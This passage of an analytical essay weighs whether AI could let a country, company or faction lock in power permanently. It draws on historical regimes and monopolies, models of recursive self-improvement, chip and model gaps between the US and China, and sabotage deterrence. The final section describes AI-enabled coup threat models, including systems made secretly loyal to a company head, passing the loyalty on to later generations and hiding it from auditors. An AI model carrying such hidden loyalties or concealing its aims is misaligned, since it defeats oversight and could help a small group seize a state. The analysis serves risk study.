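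The shoguns' policy worked within Japan for more than two hundred years, with 17th-century administration and no computers. Sceptics can fairly say that the resulting stagnation left the shoguns helpless against outsiders. The case supports both sides. It shows that a ruler can hold back a dangerous technology for a very long time, but that doing so is safe only if nobody elsewhere is developing it.

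### Defection and hidden opposition

East Germany had one of the most thorough surveillance systems ever built. By 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and over 170,000 informants, together roughly one in sixty East Germans. The Berlin Wall, built in 1961, stopped people from leaving, and Soviet troops, who had crushed an uprising in 1953, protected the regime from revolt.

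In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev made it clear that Soviet troops would not intervene again. Hungary opened its border with Austria, and thousands of East Germans left through it. Weekly protests in Leipzig grew from about a thousand people in early September to about 70,000 on 9 October. Armed police and soldiers were waiting in the city, but no order to shoot came. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. The ruling party lost a free election in March 1990, and East Germany ceased to exist that October, after 41 years.

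Almost nobody expected the East German revolution of 1989. The economist Timur Kuran, in *Now Out of Never* (1991), cites a survey taken a few months later in which 76% of East Germans said it had completely surprised them. Kuran argues that people under a repressive government hide what they think, so each of them underestimates how many others want it gone. In his account, each person has a threshold, which is the number of open opponents it would take for them to join in. It depends on how much they dislike the government, how much pretending bothers them, and how dangerous it is to speak out.

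A country of ten people is enough to show how this works. Suppose that their thresholds are

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10.

The person with a threshold of 0 will protest whatever anyone else does. Everyone else will join only if at least two people are already protesting, so the protest stays at one person and the government looks secure.

Suppose one of the people with a threshold of 2 has a bad day at work, and their threshold falls to 1. They join, which makes two protesters. The other person with a threshold of 2 then joins, followed by the person with a threshold of 3. The protest keeps growing until nine of the ten have joined, all except the person with a threshold of 10.

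The same bad day could also have changed almost nothing. If the original thresholds had been

0, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10,

the protest would have grown from one person to two and stopped, because nobody left would join a crowd of two. The two countries differ by a single point in one person's threshold. No secret police force could measure opinion that accurately, and people may not know their own thresholds until the moment comes. An interview about the work of the legal scholar Cass Sunstein by 80,000 Hours describes social change of this kind as fundamentally unpredictable.

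Kuran's model supports the sceptics because it implies that a quiet country may be close to revolution. It also qualifies Pierson's point that protest can die away as a ruler approaches permanent control. The country would be quiet in either case, so the absence of protest is weak evidence of how close a ruler is to a point of no return.

But in the model, a government could also prevent a revolution with little effort if it knew whom to watch. In the first country, the police only have to arrest the person with a threshold of 0. The person whose threshold has fallen to 1 then has nobody to follow, and no one protests, although the other nine are just as unhappy as before. The Stasi had files on millions of people but couldn't tell which of them would start a cascade. Better prediction could allow governments to prevent some of these revolutions.

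The cascade also succeeded only because soldiers had thresholds of their own. Svolik relates that Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered his security forces to disperse the crowds in Romania that December, but as protests spread across the country, the army refused to go on using force. Within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest, and he and his wife were soon executed by firing squad.

### Death and succession

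The Soviet Union and China both changed course after the deaths of rulers nobody had been able to remove. Stalin had killed or imprisoned anyone who might have challenged him, and he controlled the party, the police and the army. He died in March 1953, after dominating the country for about 25 years. Within weeks his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners, and in 1956 Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes to a party congress.

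Mao Zedong ruled China for 27 years, through a famine that killed tens of millions of people and then the Cultural Revolution. Less than a month after he died in September 1976, his rivals within the party arrested his closest radical allies. By the end of 1978 Deng Xiaoping was in charge and had begun to open the economy.

In both countries, succession ended the ruler's policies but the party stayed in power. The Soviet party ruled for another 38 years. It fell in 1991, after 74 years in power, when Gorbachev lost control of his attempt to reform the system. China's party has now ruled for 77 years. Whether these count as cases of entrenched power ending depends on whether the ruler or the party held the power.

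Regimes generally survive when a dictator dies in office. ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* reports on research by Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor into all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of cases the regime was still intact a year later, compared with 43% when dictators left power in other ways. Islam Karimov had led Uzbekistan for 25 years when he died in 2016. Under the constitution the chairman of the Senate should have taken over, but the elite chose the prime minister instead, and, according to Good Authority, very little upheaval followed.

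This holds fairly well even where one person dominates. A researcher told Meduza (2023) that personalist rulers who last twenty years mostly leave power by dying, and that their regimes survive the death about 80% of the time because the elite has a strong interest in preserving the status quo. These figures are weaker evidence that a regime can stay locked in for centuries. If each leader's death carried a 13% chance of collapse, a regime would have only a 25% chance of surviving ten of them. The 87% that stay intact also include cases like Stalin's and Mao's, where the new leaders dropped much of what the old one had stood for.

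In *What the Future Holds*, Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes have been short-lived by nature or by accident. He traces most of the ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China to succession. He argues that a totalitarian regime can last only if its successive leaders share the founder's beliefs. But as long as freer countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what they learn tends to weaken their commitment to those beliefs. He therefore sees great danger in any technology that solves the succession problem and in any move towards world government.

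Caplan gives an 80% chance that Stalin would still be in power if ageing had not killed him. Anders Sandberg, who studies long-term risks, disagrees. In the interview *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he describes a statistical model, built on databases of political leaders, of how age affects a ruler's risk of losing power. New rulers face a high risk because they have many enemies. The risk falls as they get rid of their competitors, then slowly climbs again, partly because of age. Removing the effect of ageing from the model adds four years to the present average of about twelve years in power.

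The two estimates differ widely. When Sandberg spoke, Stalin had been dead for 65 years, and an 80% chance of surviving those years means a risk of about 0.34% a year. If rulers last sixteen years on average, their risk is about 6% a year, and their chance of surviving another 65 years is under 2%.

Svolik's distinction explains much of the difference. Sandberg's average includes many rulers whose allies could still remove them, but Stalin's allies no longer could, so the average ruler's risk is a poor guide to his. Even for Stalin, though, Caplan's estimate may well be too high, since he had foreign enemies and his mind could deteriorate in other ways.

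Owen Cotton-Barratt argues in *Against immortality?* (2022) that lock-in depends on the rare ruler who would last a very long time. If 2% of dictators could keep an iron grip on their countries for a thousand years or more, existing data would be unlikely to show it, because all of them have died of old age first. If rulers didn't age, those few would also make up a growing share of those in power. Suppose that 98% of ageless rulers have a 6% risk of falling each year and the other 2% have a 0.1% risk. After a century, nine in ten of the rulers still in power would belong to the secure 2%.

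One reader replied to Cotton-Barratt that an end to ageing would also benefit a dictator's opponents, and that there are many more of them. Their numbers would help only if the dictator let them organise. Sandberg's result is good evidence that longer lives would not stop political change in most countries, but it is weak evidence against permanent rule, which would need only one exception in the right country.

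### A rival that catches up

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It protected this lead with secrecy, a law that barred it from sharing designs even with Britain, and an attempt to buy up the world's supply of uranium ore. In 1946 it proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, but it would have kept its own bombs until inspections were in place, and the Soviet Union refused.

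The American monopoly on nuclear weapons ended after four years, without fighting or a change of government, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. American intelligence had thought mid-1953 the most likely date. The Soviet Union had able physicists of its own, found uranium in the part of Europe its army occupied, and received detailed plans from spies, above all Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the American project.

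The United States could have used its nuclear monopoly to prevent a Soviet bomb, and a few people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, talked of threatening war. But it had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and around 50 in mid-1948, while the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe. American leaders also did not want another war. The monopoly did not even deter the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948.

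The American atomic monopoly gives sceptics considerable support. A decisive weapon did not give its owner decisive control, outsiders copied it sooner than expected, and a democracy chose not to exploit its advantage fully. But the comparison with AI fails at one important point, because an atomic bomb does not help design the next one, so the American lead had no feedback loop. AI systems already do a growing share of AI research, and a lead that speeds up its owner's progress could last longer or grow before rivals catch up.

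### Courts and new technology

John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil had a self-reinforcing advantage. Because it shipped so much oil, railways gave it secret discounts. The discounts let it undercut other refiners and buy them, which gave it even more oil to ship. By about 1880 it controlled roughly 90% of American refining, and it later built a network of pipelines that competitors could not match.

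In 1911 the Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil into 34 companies under the Sherman Act of 1890. The company had dominated the oil industry for about thirty years, but new competitors had already reduced its share of refining to around two-thirds, mainly by using oil from fields in Texas and elsewhere that it did not control. The court therefore ended a monopoly that was already weakening. The break-up removed Rockefeller's control of the industry but made him richer, because shares in the successor companies soared.

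AT&T lost its telephone monopoly in the 1890s and later built another. When Alexander Graham Bell's patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of small companies entered the market, and by 1907 they had about half of America's telephones. AT&T recovered by buying competitors and refusing to connect others to its long-distance lines. A telephone is more useful when it can reach more people, so customers drifted back to the largest network. In 1913 the company settled an antitrust dispute by promising to limit its acquisitions and connect independent firms. It then became a regulated monopoly and remained one for about seventy years.

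Microwave radio reopened the market by letting a small company, MCI, carry long-distance calls without laying cables across the country. Regulators allowed MCI to compete, and the government sued AT&T in 1974. Under a settlement, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies on 1 January 1984, and they became seven separate firms. Several of these later merged, and in 2005 one bought AT&T and took its name. A court can break up a company, but the pieces may merge again if the increasing returns remain.

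IBM lost its dominance because the computer industry changed before the government's antitrust case could decide anything. In the 1960s the company had about 70% of the market for large computers, and customers who had written programs for its machines found it expensive to leave. The government sued in January 1969 and dropped the case thirteen years later, by which time smaller machines from other makers had changed the industry. IBM had launched its own personal computer in 1981, but Microsoft, which supplied the operating system, and Intel, which supplied the processor, ended up with most of the profits. By 1993 IBM was losing billions of dollars a year.

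Some historians think the lawsuit made IBM more cautious with competitors, which helped them grow. Either way, IBM remained the leading maker of large computers, but those computers came to matter less. The same could happen to an AI company whose methods went out of date, although a company whose systems did the best research would also be well placed to discover the new methods.

None of these companies controlled the courts that judged it or the inventors who overtook it. They had influence, which AT&T used heavily to delay its break-up, but each had power over only one industry. A person or group with power over the state itself would be harder for courts or rivals to remove.

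### How much the record can show

Some entrenched regimes have not broken. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, longer than the Soviet Union existed. The regime survived the loss of most of its Soviet support after 1990, a famine that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people, and transfers of power from father to son in 1994 and 2011. It has had protection from China and, since 2006, nuclear weapons. It also controls movement, information and careers so tightly that its citizens have little chance to learn one another's views.

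North Korea shows that a poor country using mostly old-fashioned methods can block nearly every escape route for three generations. It does not show that the regime is permanent, because a regime with the 2% yearly risk that Geddes and colleagues found for monarchies would have about a one in five chance of lasting 78 years by luck alone. It would be surprising if none of the 280 regimes in their data had lasted that long.

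The way people choose examples also favors the claim that all entrenched power breaks. Nobody knows how long a regime will last until it ends, so a list of completed cases contains only failures. It leaves out regimes still in power, such as China's Communist Party and the Saudi monarchy, which are the ones that might last. The Catholic Church only partly supports either side. It has kept its identity and line of leaders for well over a thousand years, but its teaching on matters such as religious freedom has changed greatly, much as Hanson would expect.

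Sandberg describes another selection effect in the interview with Wiblin and Harris. Seventy years without a nuclear war might mean that the world is safe, or that only lucky worlds have anyone left to ask whether it is. A permanent world ruler would bias the historical evidence in a similar way, since people under such a ruler might not be free to debate whether entrenched power always breaks. The effect is probably weaker than with nuclear war, because most of them would still be alive.

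A list of fallen rulers also leaves out the people who never recovered from their rule. Spanish forces and their local allies destroyed the Aztec state in 1521. Spain lost Mexico in 1821, as sceptics would predict, but the Aztec state did not come back. Under the predictive definition of lock-in, the conquest permanently narrowed the range of likely futures even though Spanish rule did not last. A temporary lead in AI could likewise have permanent effects.

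Even if all 280 of those regimes had ended, that would not rule out a small chance of a regime becoming permanent. If each had started with a 1% chance of becoming permanent, there would still have been a 6% chance that none did. A 1% risk would be serious for a regime that governed the whole world, and the historical record contains no such regime.

How autocrats lose power has also changed over time. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that coups removed a smaller share of autocrats after the Cold War, and popular revolts a larger one. They attribute part of the change to the United States and its allies, whose priorities changed after the Soviet Union collapsed. The number of military regimes then fell sharply. If a shift in foreign policy could change how rulers fall within a generation, figures from 1946 to 2010 are a weak basis for predicting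 what happens to rulers whose soldiers, police and advisers are AI systems.

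## Whether a lead in AI grows faster than rivals catch up

Unlike an atomic bomb, AI can help design its own successor, so a lead in AI might last longer than the American nuclear monopoly did, or even grow. But rivals also learn from the leader, and in the small model of the loop, faster copying raised the threshold a holder had to cross. Much of the disagreement about lock-in is therefore about whether AI speeds up the leader's research more than copying speeds up everyone else's.

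### AI that does AI research

AI improving AI is usually called "recursive self-improvement". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model it as a set of feedback loops. In the core loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. They measure algorithms by efficiency, meaning how little computing power a developer needs to train a model of a given ability. Each algorithmic discovery can also directly make the next one easier or harder.

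The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Write A for algorithmic efficiency, A' for the speed at which it improves, and C for capability. Progress then accelerates by itself, without any extra researchers or chips, when

ε(A', A) + ε(A', C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, and the product is the core loop. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the first term is well below 1 because good ideas get harder to find, so the core loop has to make up the difference.

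Cunningham and colleagues rearrange this into three factors whose product must be greater than 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

| Factor | How to measure it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | Growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in research effort | About 1, since both have roughly tripled each year |
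| Effect of capability on research | Extra research effort from one more ECI point | Almost no direct evidence |
| Effect of algorithms on capability | ECI points gained when efficiency rises 2.7-fold | About 6.5 |

The product exceeds 1 only if the missing factor is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point must make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by 15%.

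The real figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. By April 2026, engineers at Anthropic estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If that is right, each of the 16 points raised productivity by about 9%. Productivity would have had to rise about ninefold over those points to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

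At 9% a point, the product of the three factors is about 0.56. Each gain in the growth rate of algorithms then leads to a further gain 0.56 times as large, so the total comes to about 2.3 times the initial gain. Progress is faster than it would be without the loop, but it still depends on people adding researchers and chips.

The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models probably add more per point than earlier ones did. A separate calculation suggests that companies are still some way from the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues show that the missing factor should equal the share of research spending that goes to running AI, multiplied by a number that measures the value of better AI relative to more AI. Estimates from 2023 imply that this number is between 0.15 and 0.3, in which case a company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running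 AI to reach the threshold. Those estimates are old, and companies are moving quickly toward that level of spending. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

An acceleration could also stop soon after it started. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If ideas became plentiful and chips didn't, many ideas would go untested for a while. Some algorithms are also close to their limits. If a program already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, for example, no discovery can do more than double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, and think that AI might accelerate in areas where a computer can check the answer, such as code and mathematics, well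 before it accelerates in messier work. A lead in mathematics would bring less political power than a lead in running an army or an economy.

Who could pull far ahead in AI depends on how much chips matter. If good algorithms were enough, a small company could do it with one discovery, and its rivals might not notice until late. If chips remain the bottleneck, the likely leader is whoever already has the most of them, which is much easier to foresee.

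### What a lead of three months is worth

People usually state the lead in months, but its practical value depends on how fast AI is improving. If capability doubles every D months and the leader is L months ahead, the leader has 2^(L/D) times the follower's capability.

| Capability doubles every | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 1.26 times | 1.6 times | 2 times |
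| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 2.8 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times | 512 times |

A follower could stay exactly three months behind the leader and still go from slightly worse to unable to compete. A stable gap in months is therefore weak evidence that a lead is harmless.

"Capability" here must be something that can double, such as the length of task an AI system can complete. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used task length to compare closed models, which their developers keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind. Closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so this lag meant they could complete tasks 1.74 times as long. Open-weight models' task length was doubling every 3.9 months, so they would catch up in about eleven months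 if both trends continued. Trends like these rarely last that long, so the calculation is more useful as an example of the arithmetic than as a forecast.

The leader's advantage might also be brief. Suppose that a follower is three months behind the leader, and that capability doubles every month for half a year and then reaches a ceiling. The leader at times has eight times the follower's capability, but the follower reaches the same ceiling three months later. To make its lead permanent, the leader would have to act before then, such as by disabling its rivals' weapons or taking control of the supply of chips.

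How much the leader could do with its lead depends on whether everything else speeds up as well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade. At that speed, three months would bring two and a half years of ordinary progress. But factories would still take time to build, and soldiers, officials and voters would not think ten times faster.

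### How rivals keep up

In late 2026 the best open-weight models were a few months behind closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured each open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model had first matched its score. The best open-weight model, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its developer, Moonshot AI, released it on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

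The gap at release has shown no clear trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months it had found earlier.

Other measures are less favourable to the followers:

- In cybersecurity, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about where closed models had been half a year before.
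- *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the secret tests are probably the better guide.
- Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put American labs six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones in November 2026.

So Chinese developers probably lag by closer to six months than three, if ability at unfamiliar tasks is what counts. But a follower can be dangerous without catching up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM-5.3 worked out how to break into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Whoever holds the lead might still be vulnerable to such attacks, even with far better AI.

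The gaps among the leading American companies are much smaller. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score on the ECI, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 to Astra's 169. At present this looks like the usual exchange of first place, but if the 15% threshold were met, a five-point jump would double research productivity, so even this modest lead could matter.

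Followers catch up partly by distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that distillation explains why the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones since early 2025. It says the delay is too regular for independent research and fits a cycle of copying each American model and releasing the result. The institute campaigns for a tougher policy on China, and the regular delay is weaker evidence of distillation than it suggests, because labs that read the same papers and compete for the same customers could also settle into a steady lag.

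However, some evidence suggests that copying matters a great deal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. At that disadvantage, a follower working alone would go from three months behind to nearly nine within a year. The gaps Raschka measured have not grown that fast. Either Parrack's figure is too high for the past two years, or Chinese labs got about half of their progress from the leaders' work.

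A rival could also copy a trained model by stealing the files that make it up. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can do this, because the theft could erase much of the lead overnight. The rival would still need chips to run the model and skilled staff to improve it.

China also has a feedback loop. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, describes how cheap, open Chinese models spread quickly and how openness helps Chinese labs improve on one another's work. Openness also makes up for a shortage of chips. In *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, Krywko (2026) reports that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Once Moonshot released the model's weights, other organisations could run K3 on their own machines.

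### What could widen the gap

The biggest difference between the United States and its rivals is in chips. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The new capacity sold worldwide each quarter is doubling about every nine months. At that rate, a country with a seventh of the leader's computing power is just over two years behind. China's models are much less than two years behind, so its labs have been getting a lot out of few chips, other people's discoveries, or both.

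Estimates of China's share of AI computing power depend on whether they include smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, less than any one of the biggest American cloud companies. This excludes smuggled chips, and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

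Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated this in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* by counting cooling units on satellite images. Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, and Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

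China's weakness in chip manufacturing will be hard to fix quickly. Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia, and each is less powerful, so its total output of computing power is about 1/25 of Nvidia's. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to improve a good deal by 2030 but not to catch up, because American export controls restrict its means of expanding production. The United States is also vulnerable, because one company in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips it depends on.

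Money widens the gap too. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba plans to spend about $53 billion over three years. On average, each American company would spend roughly nine times as much a year as Alibaba. Customers pay for the best models, and companies use the revenue to buy chips and train the next ones. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in their fuller model, where it can cause an acceleration even if the core loop is too weak to do so alone. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs might also pull ahead by training continually on their users' feedback, which companies that give their models away may never see.

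Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, argue that China's huge expansion of power generation could help it narrow the US lead in AI. Electricity cannot replace missing chips, but it could become scarcer than chips if Huawei makes more of them and American data centres have to wait for grid connections.

Governments can also widen the gap deliberately. Anthropic has urged American policymakers to tighten chip controls and disrupt distillation while there is still a chance to "lock in that lead". Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy because its models compete with China's. Its proposal is also an example of the loop, since a company with a lead in AI is asking a government to use political power to extend that lead. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, also see only a short time for democracies to pull ahead.

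The published gaps leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that the leading labs may have reached a given score earlier with private models. If the leader's internal model is three months ahead of its public one and the follower has nothing in reserve, a public gap of three months is really six. Rivals also cannot distil a model that is available only inside the company that built it. Parrack mentions that OpenAI cancelled a release in September 2026 because of safety concerns. If companies keep their best systems private because of such concerns or the value of the research, the public gap could stay at three months while the real one grows.

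### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country might become dominant by growing, without attacking anyone. If a country started with a quarter of the world's output, and AI doubled its economy every year while the rest of the world did not grow, it would produce 91% of the world's output after five years.

But if other countries follow the same path one year later, the leader's share of world output rises from 25% to 40% in the first year and then stays there. If economies could double every two months, the same one-year delay would give the leader 96%. So a country could outgrow the rest if growth became extremely fast and the technology also spread slowly, but either condition alone would not be enough.

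Parrack argues that the American advantage in chips would matter even if Chinese AI were just as good, because the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers. If China put half of its computing power into research and an American lab used the same amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for other uses as China would.

AI workers would still need factories, mines, power stations and robots, and China is strong in several of these. A leader that wanted to double its economy every few months would probably need materials from countries that could refuse to sell them or demand access to the technology in return. It would also run out of good sites for mines and power stations at home. These limits make it unlikely that one country would outgrow the rest while the others did nothing. They would matter less if robots could build more robots from common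 materials, or if the leader took what it needed by force.

### Sabotage as a check on the leader

Rivals who expect to fall permanently behind might act before that happens. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state seeking sole control of superintelligence should expect other states to sabotage its project. A rival would expect the leader either to succeed and be able to dominate it, or to lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Either outcome would be bad enough to justify stopping the project.

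Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang used the term "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, for a situation in which rivals would sabotage any government's bid for dominance in AI. A rival could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, go on to attack power supplies, and bomb data centres as a last resort. If every government knew this, none would try to gain dominance. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommended that governments make clear what they would do at each stage, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them to avoid attacks based on false alarms.

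Their argument has some support, because a saboteur can cancel a lead without destroying the leader's project. A three-month delay cancels a three-month lead, provided that the follower can keep working. Data centres are also large, easy to find and dependent on outside power.

Deterrence requires rivals to know when to act, which may be its main weakness. Satellite images can show how many cooling towers a data center has, but not whether a company has a new algorithm or whether its internal AI has started to make research more productive. There would also be no single event that marked the start of a bid for dominance. A government that attacked early would look like the aggressor, but if it waited for proof, it might have only weeks left to act.

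The threat also has to be believable. Bombing an American or Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, so a government might prefer to fall behind. Cyberattacks are less dangerous, but the damage is usually temporary. The nearest precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. It delayed the Iranian programme without ending it. An AI developer can keep copies of its models in several places, so it would probably recover sooner than a centrifuge plant.

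The leader would also have the best AI for defence. Parrack argues that with nine times China's computing power, the United States could assign several AI defenders to every Chinese AI attacker. It could use the same advantage to sabotage its rivals. Deterrence therefore works best between near-equals, and would weaken as one country pulled far ahead, when it would be needed most. The most likely benefit of a deterrent threat is that it gives governments a reason to negotiate while the gap is still small. Deterrence also offers no protection against a company or faction backed by its own government if that country is already too strong for others to challenge.

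### What observation would settle the dispute

The most informative test is whether followers' delay shrinks as AI speeds up. Suppose that capability at the leading company goes from doubling every nine months to doubling every three. If the followers' true delay falls from three months to one, the leader remains 1.26 times as capable as they are. If the delay stays at three months, the ratio rises to 2. A continued rise over several generations of models, including internal ones, would show that the leader was outrunning its rivals. If the ratio instead stayed level through a large acceleration, that would be strong evidence against a runaway.

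Nobody outside the AI companies can yet measure how much better models speed up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. Randomised trials that gave some research teams a newer model than others would measure the effect better. If a model one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index made teams more than 15% more productive with the same staff and chips, Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration would be met.

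A rougher test may come sooner. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that in November 2026 the US government and American labs moved simultaneously to block China's access to smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and the outputs of American models. If Chinese labs have depended mainly on these, their models should fall well behind during 2027, and Parekh imagines the American lead growing to nine months. If the gap hardly changes even though the restrictions work, Chinese labs can keep up through their own research, and a leader would find it much harder to widen its lead.

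## Whether rulers will still need people who can refuse

A lead over other countries does not make a ruler secure at home, because people there still have to carry out the ruler's orders. No president or general can personally guard a capital, arrest a parliament and run the tax office. Rulers need a ruling coalition, whose members need soldiers, police and clerks to obey them. In Svolik's figures, insiders removed far more autocrats than crowds did, but insiders are dangerous mainly because other people will follow them.

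On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly, and commanders did not carry out orders to drag lawmakers from the chamber. The lawmakers voted 190 to 0 against martial law, which ended within about six hours of being declared. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it cited the reluctance of soldiers and police as one reason parliament had been able to act so quickly.

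Officials have helped stop coups too. In March 1920 a paramilitary brigade drove the German government out of Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Senior civil servants would not work for him, the central bank would not hand over money, and a general strike shut down the city. Kapp gave up after four days.

A coup is safer for its plotters when it needs fewer people. Suppose it needs 20 officers, and each has a 10% chance of refusing or informing on the others. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 cooperate is 12%. If the coup needs only five officers, the chance is 59%. Real plotters choose people they trust, so their odds are better, but they still have to recruit people who could refuse or inform on them.

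Rulers often keep power because too few people refuse their orders. In January 2026 Iran's rulers faced the country's largest protests since 1979. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) attributes the regime's survival to live ammunition and foreign militias, and reports that the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand. Rulers have long looked for people who won't refuse, for example by hiring foreigners or paying a palace guard well, but they have rarely been able to staff a whole army and administration this way.

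People have also gained political rights because governments needed willing soldiers. *Tearing at the Seams* (Von Knebel, 2026) reviews research that found European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when governments needed mass armies and the taxes to pay for them. A government whose machines did the fighting would have less reason to grant such rights.

### Loyal machines, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

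In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could allow a very small group, or even one person, to seize a state, including an established democracy. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at work such as military research, political strategy and hacking. Over 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any took place in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. If machines replaced those soldiers, the makers of the machines would decide whom they obey.

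A leader might get a personally loyal army by openly asking for one. In one scenario, a country facing a dangerous rival buys robots to replace soldiers. Because the head of state is commander-in-chief, it sounds reasonable to insist that the robots obey their orders. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but in the rush nobody decides which takes priority. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that a leader with such systems could later cancel an election, and that the officials who might have objected could already have lost their jobs to AI. After a coup, the new ruler could replace even the allies who had helped.

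AI systems might also have hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company could order its AI researchers to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to that person. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next, and eventually the company would sell some of these systems to the army. In 2025 this would have been very hard to hide, because it would have taken a lot of technical work by employees who might have reported it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect it to become easier once AI does that work, especially if outside auditors have weaker AI than the company they inspect. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims until a chosen moment, but the deception was basic and easy to find, so it is weak evidence that a company could fool a determined auditor.

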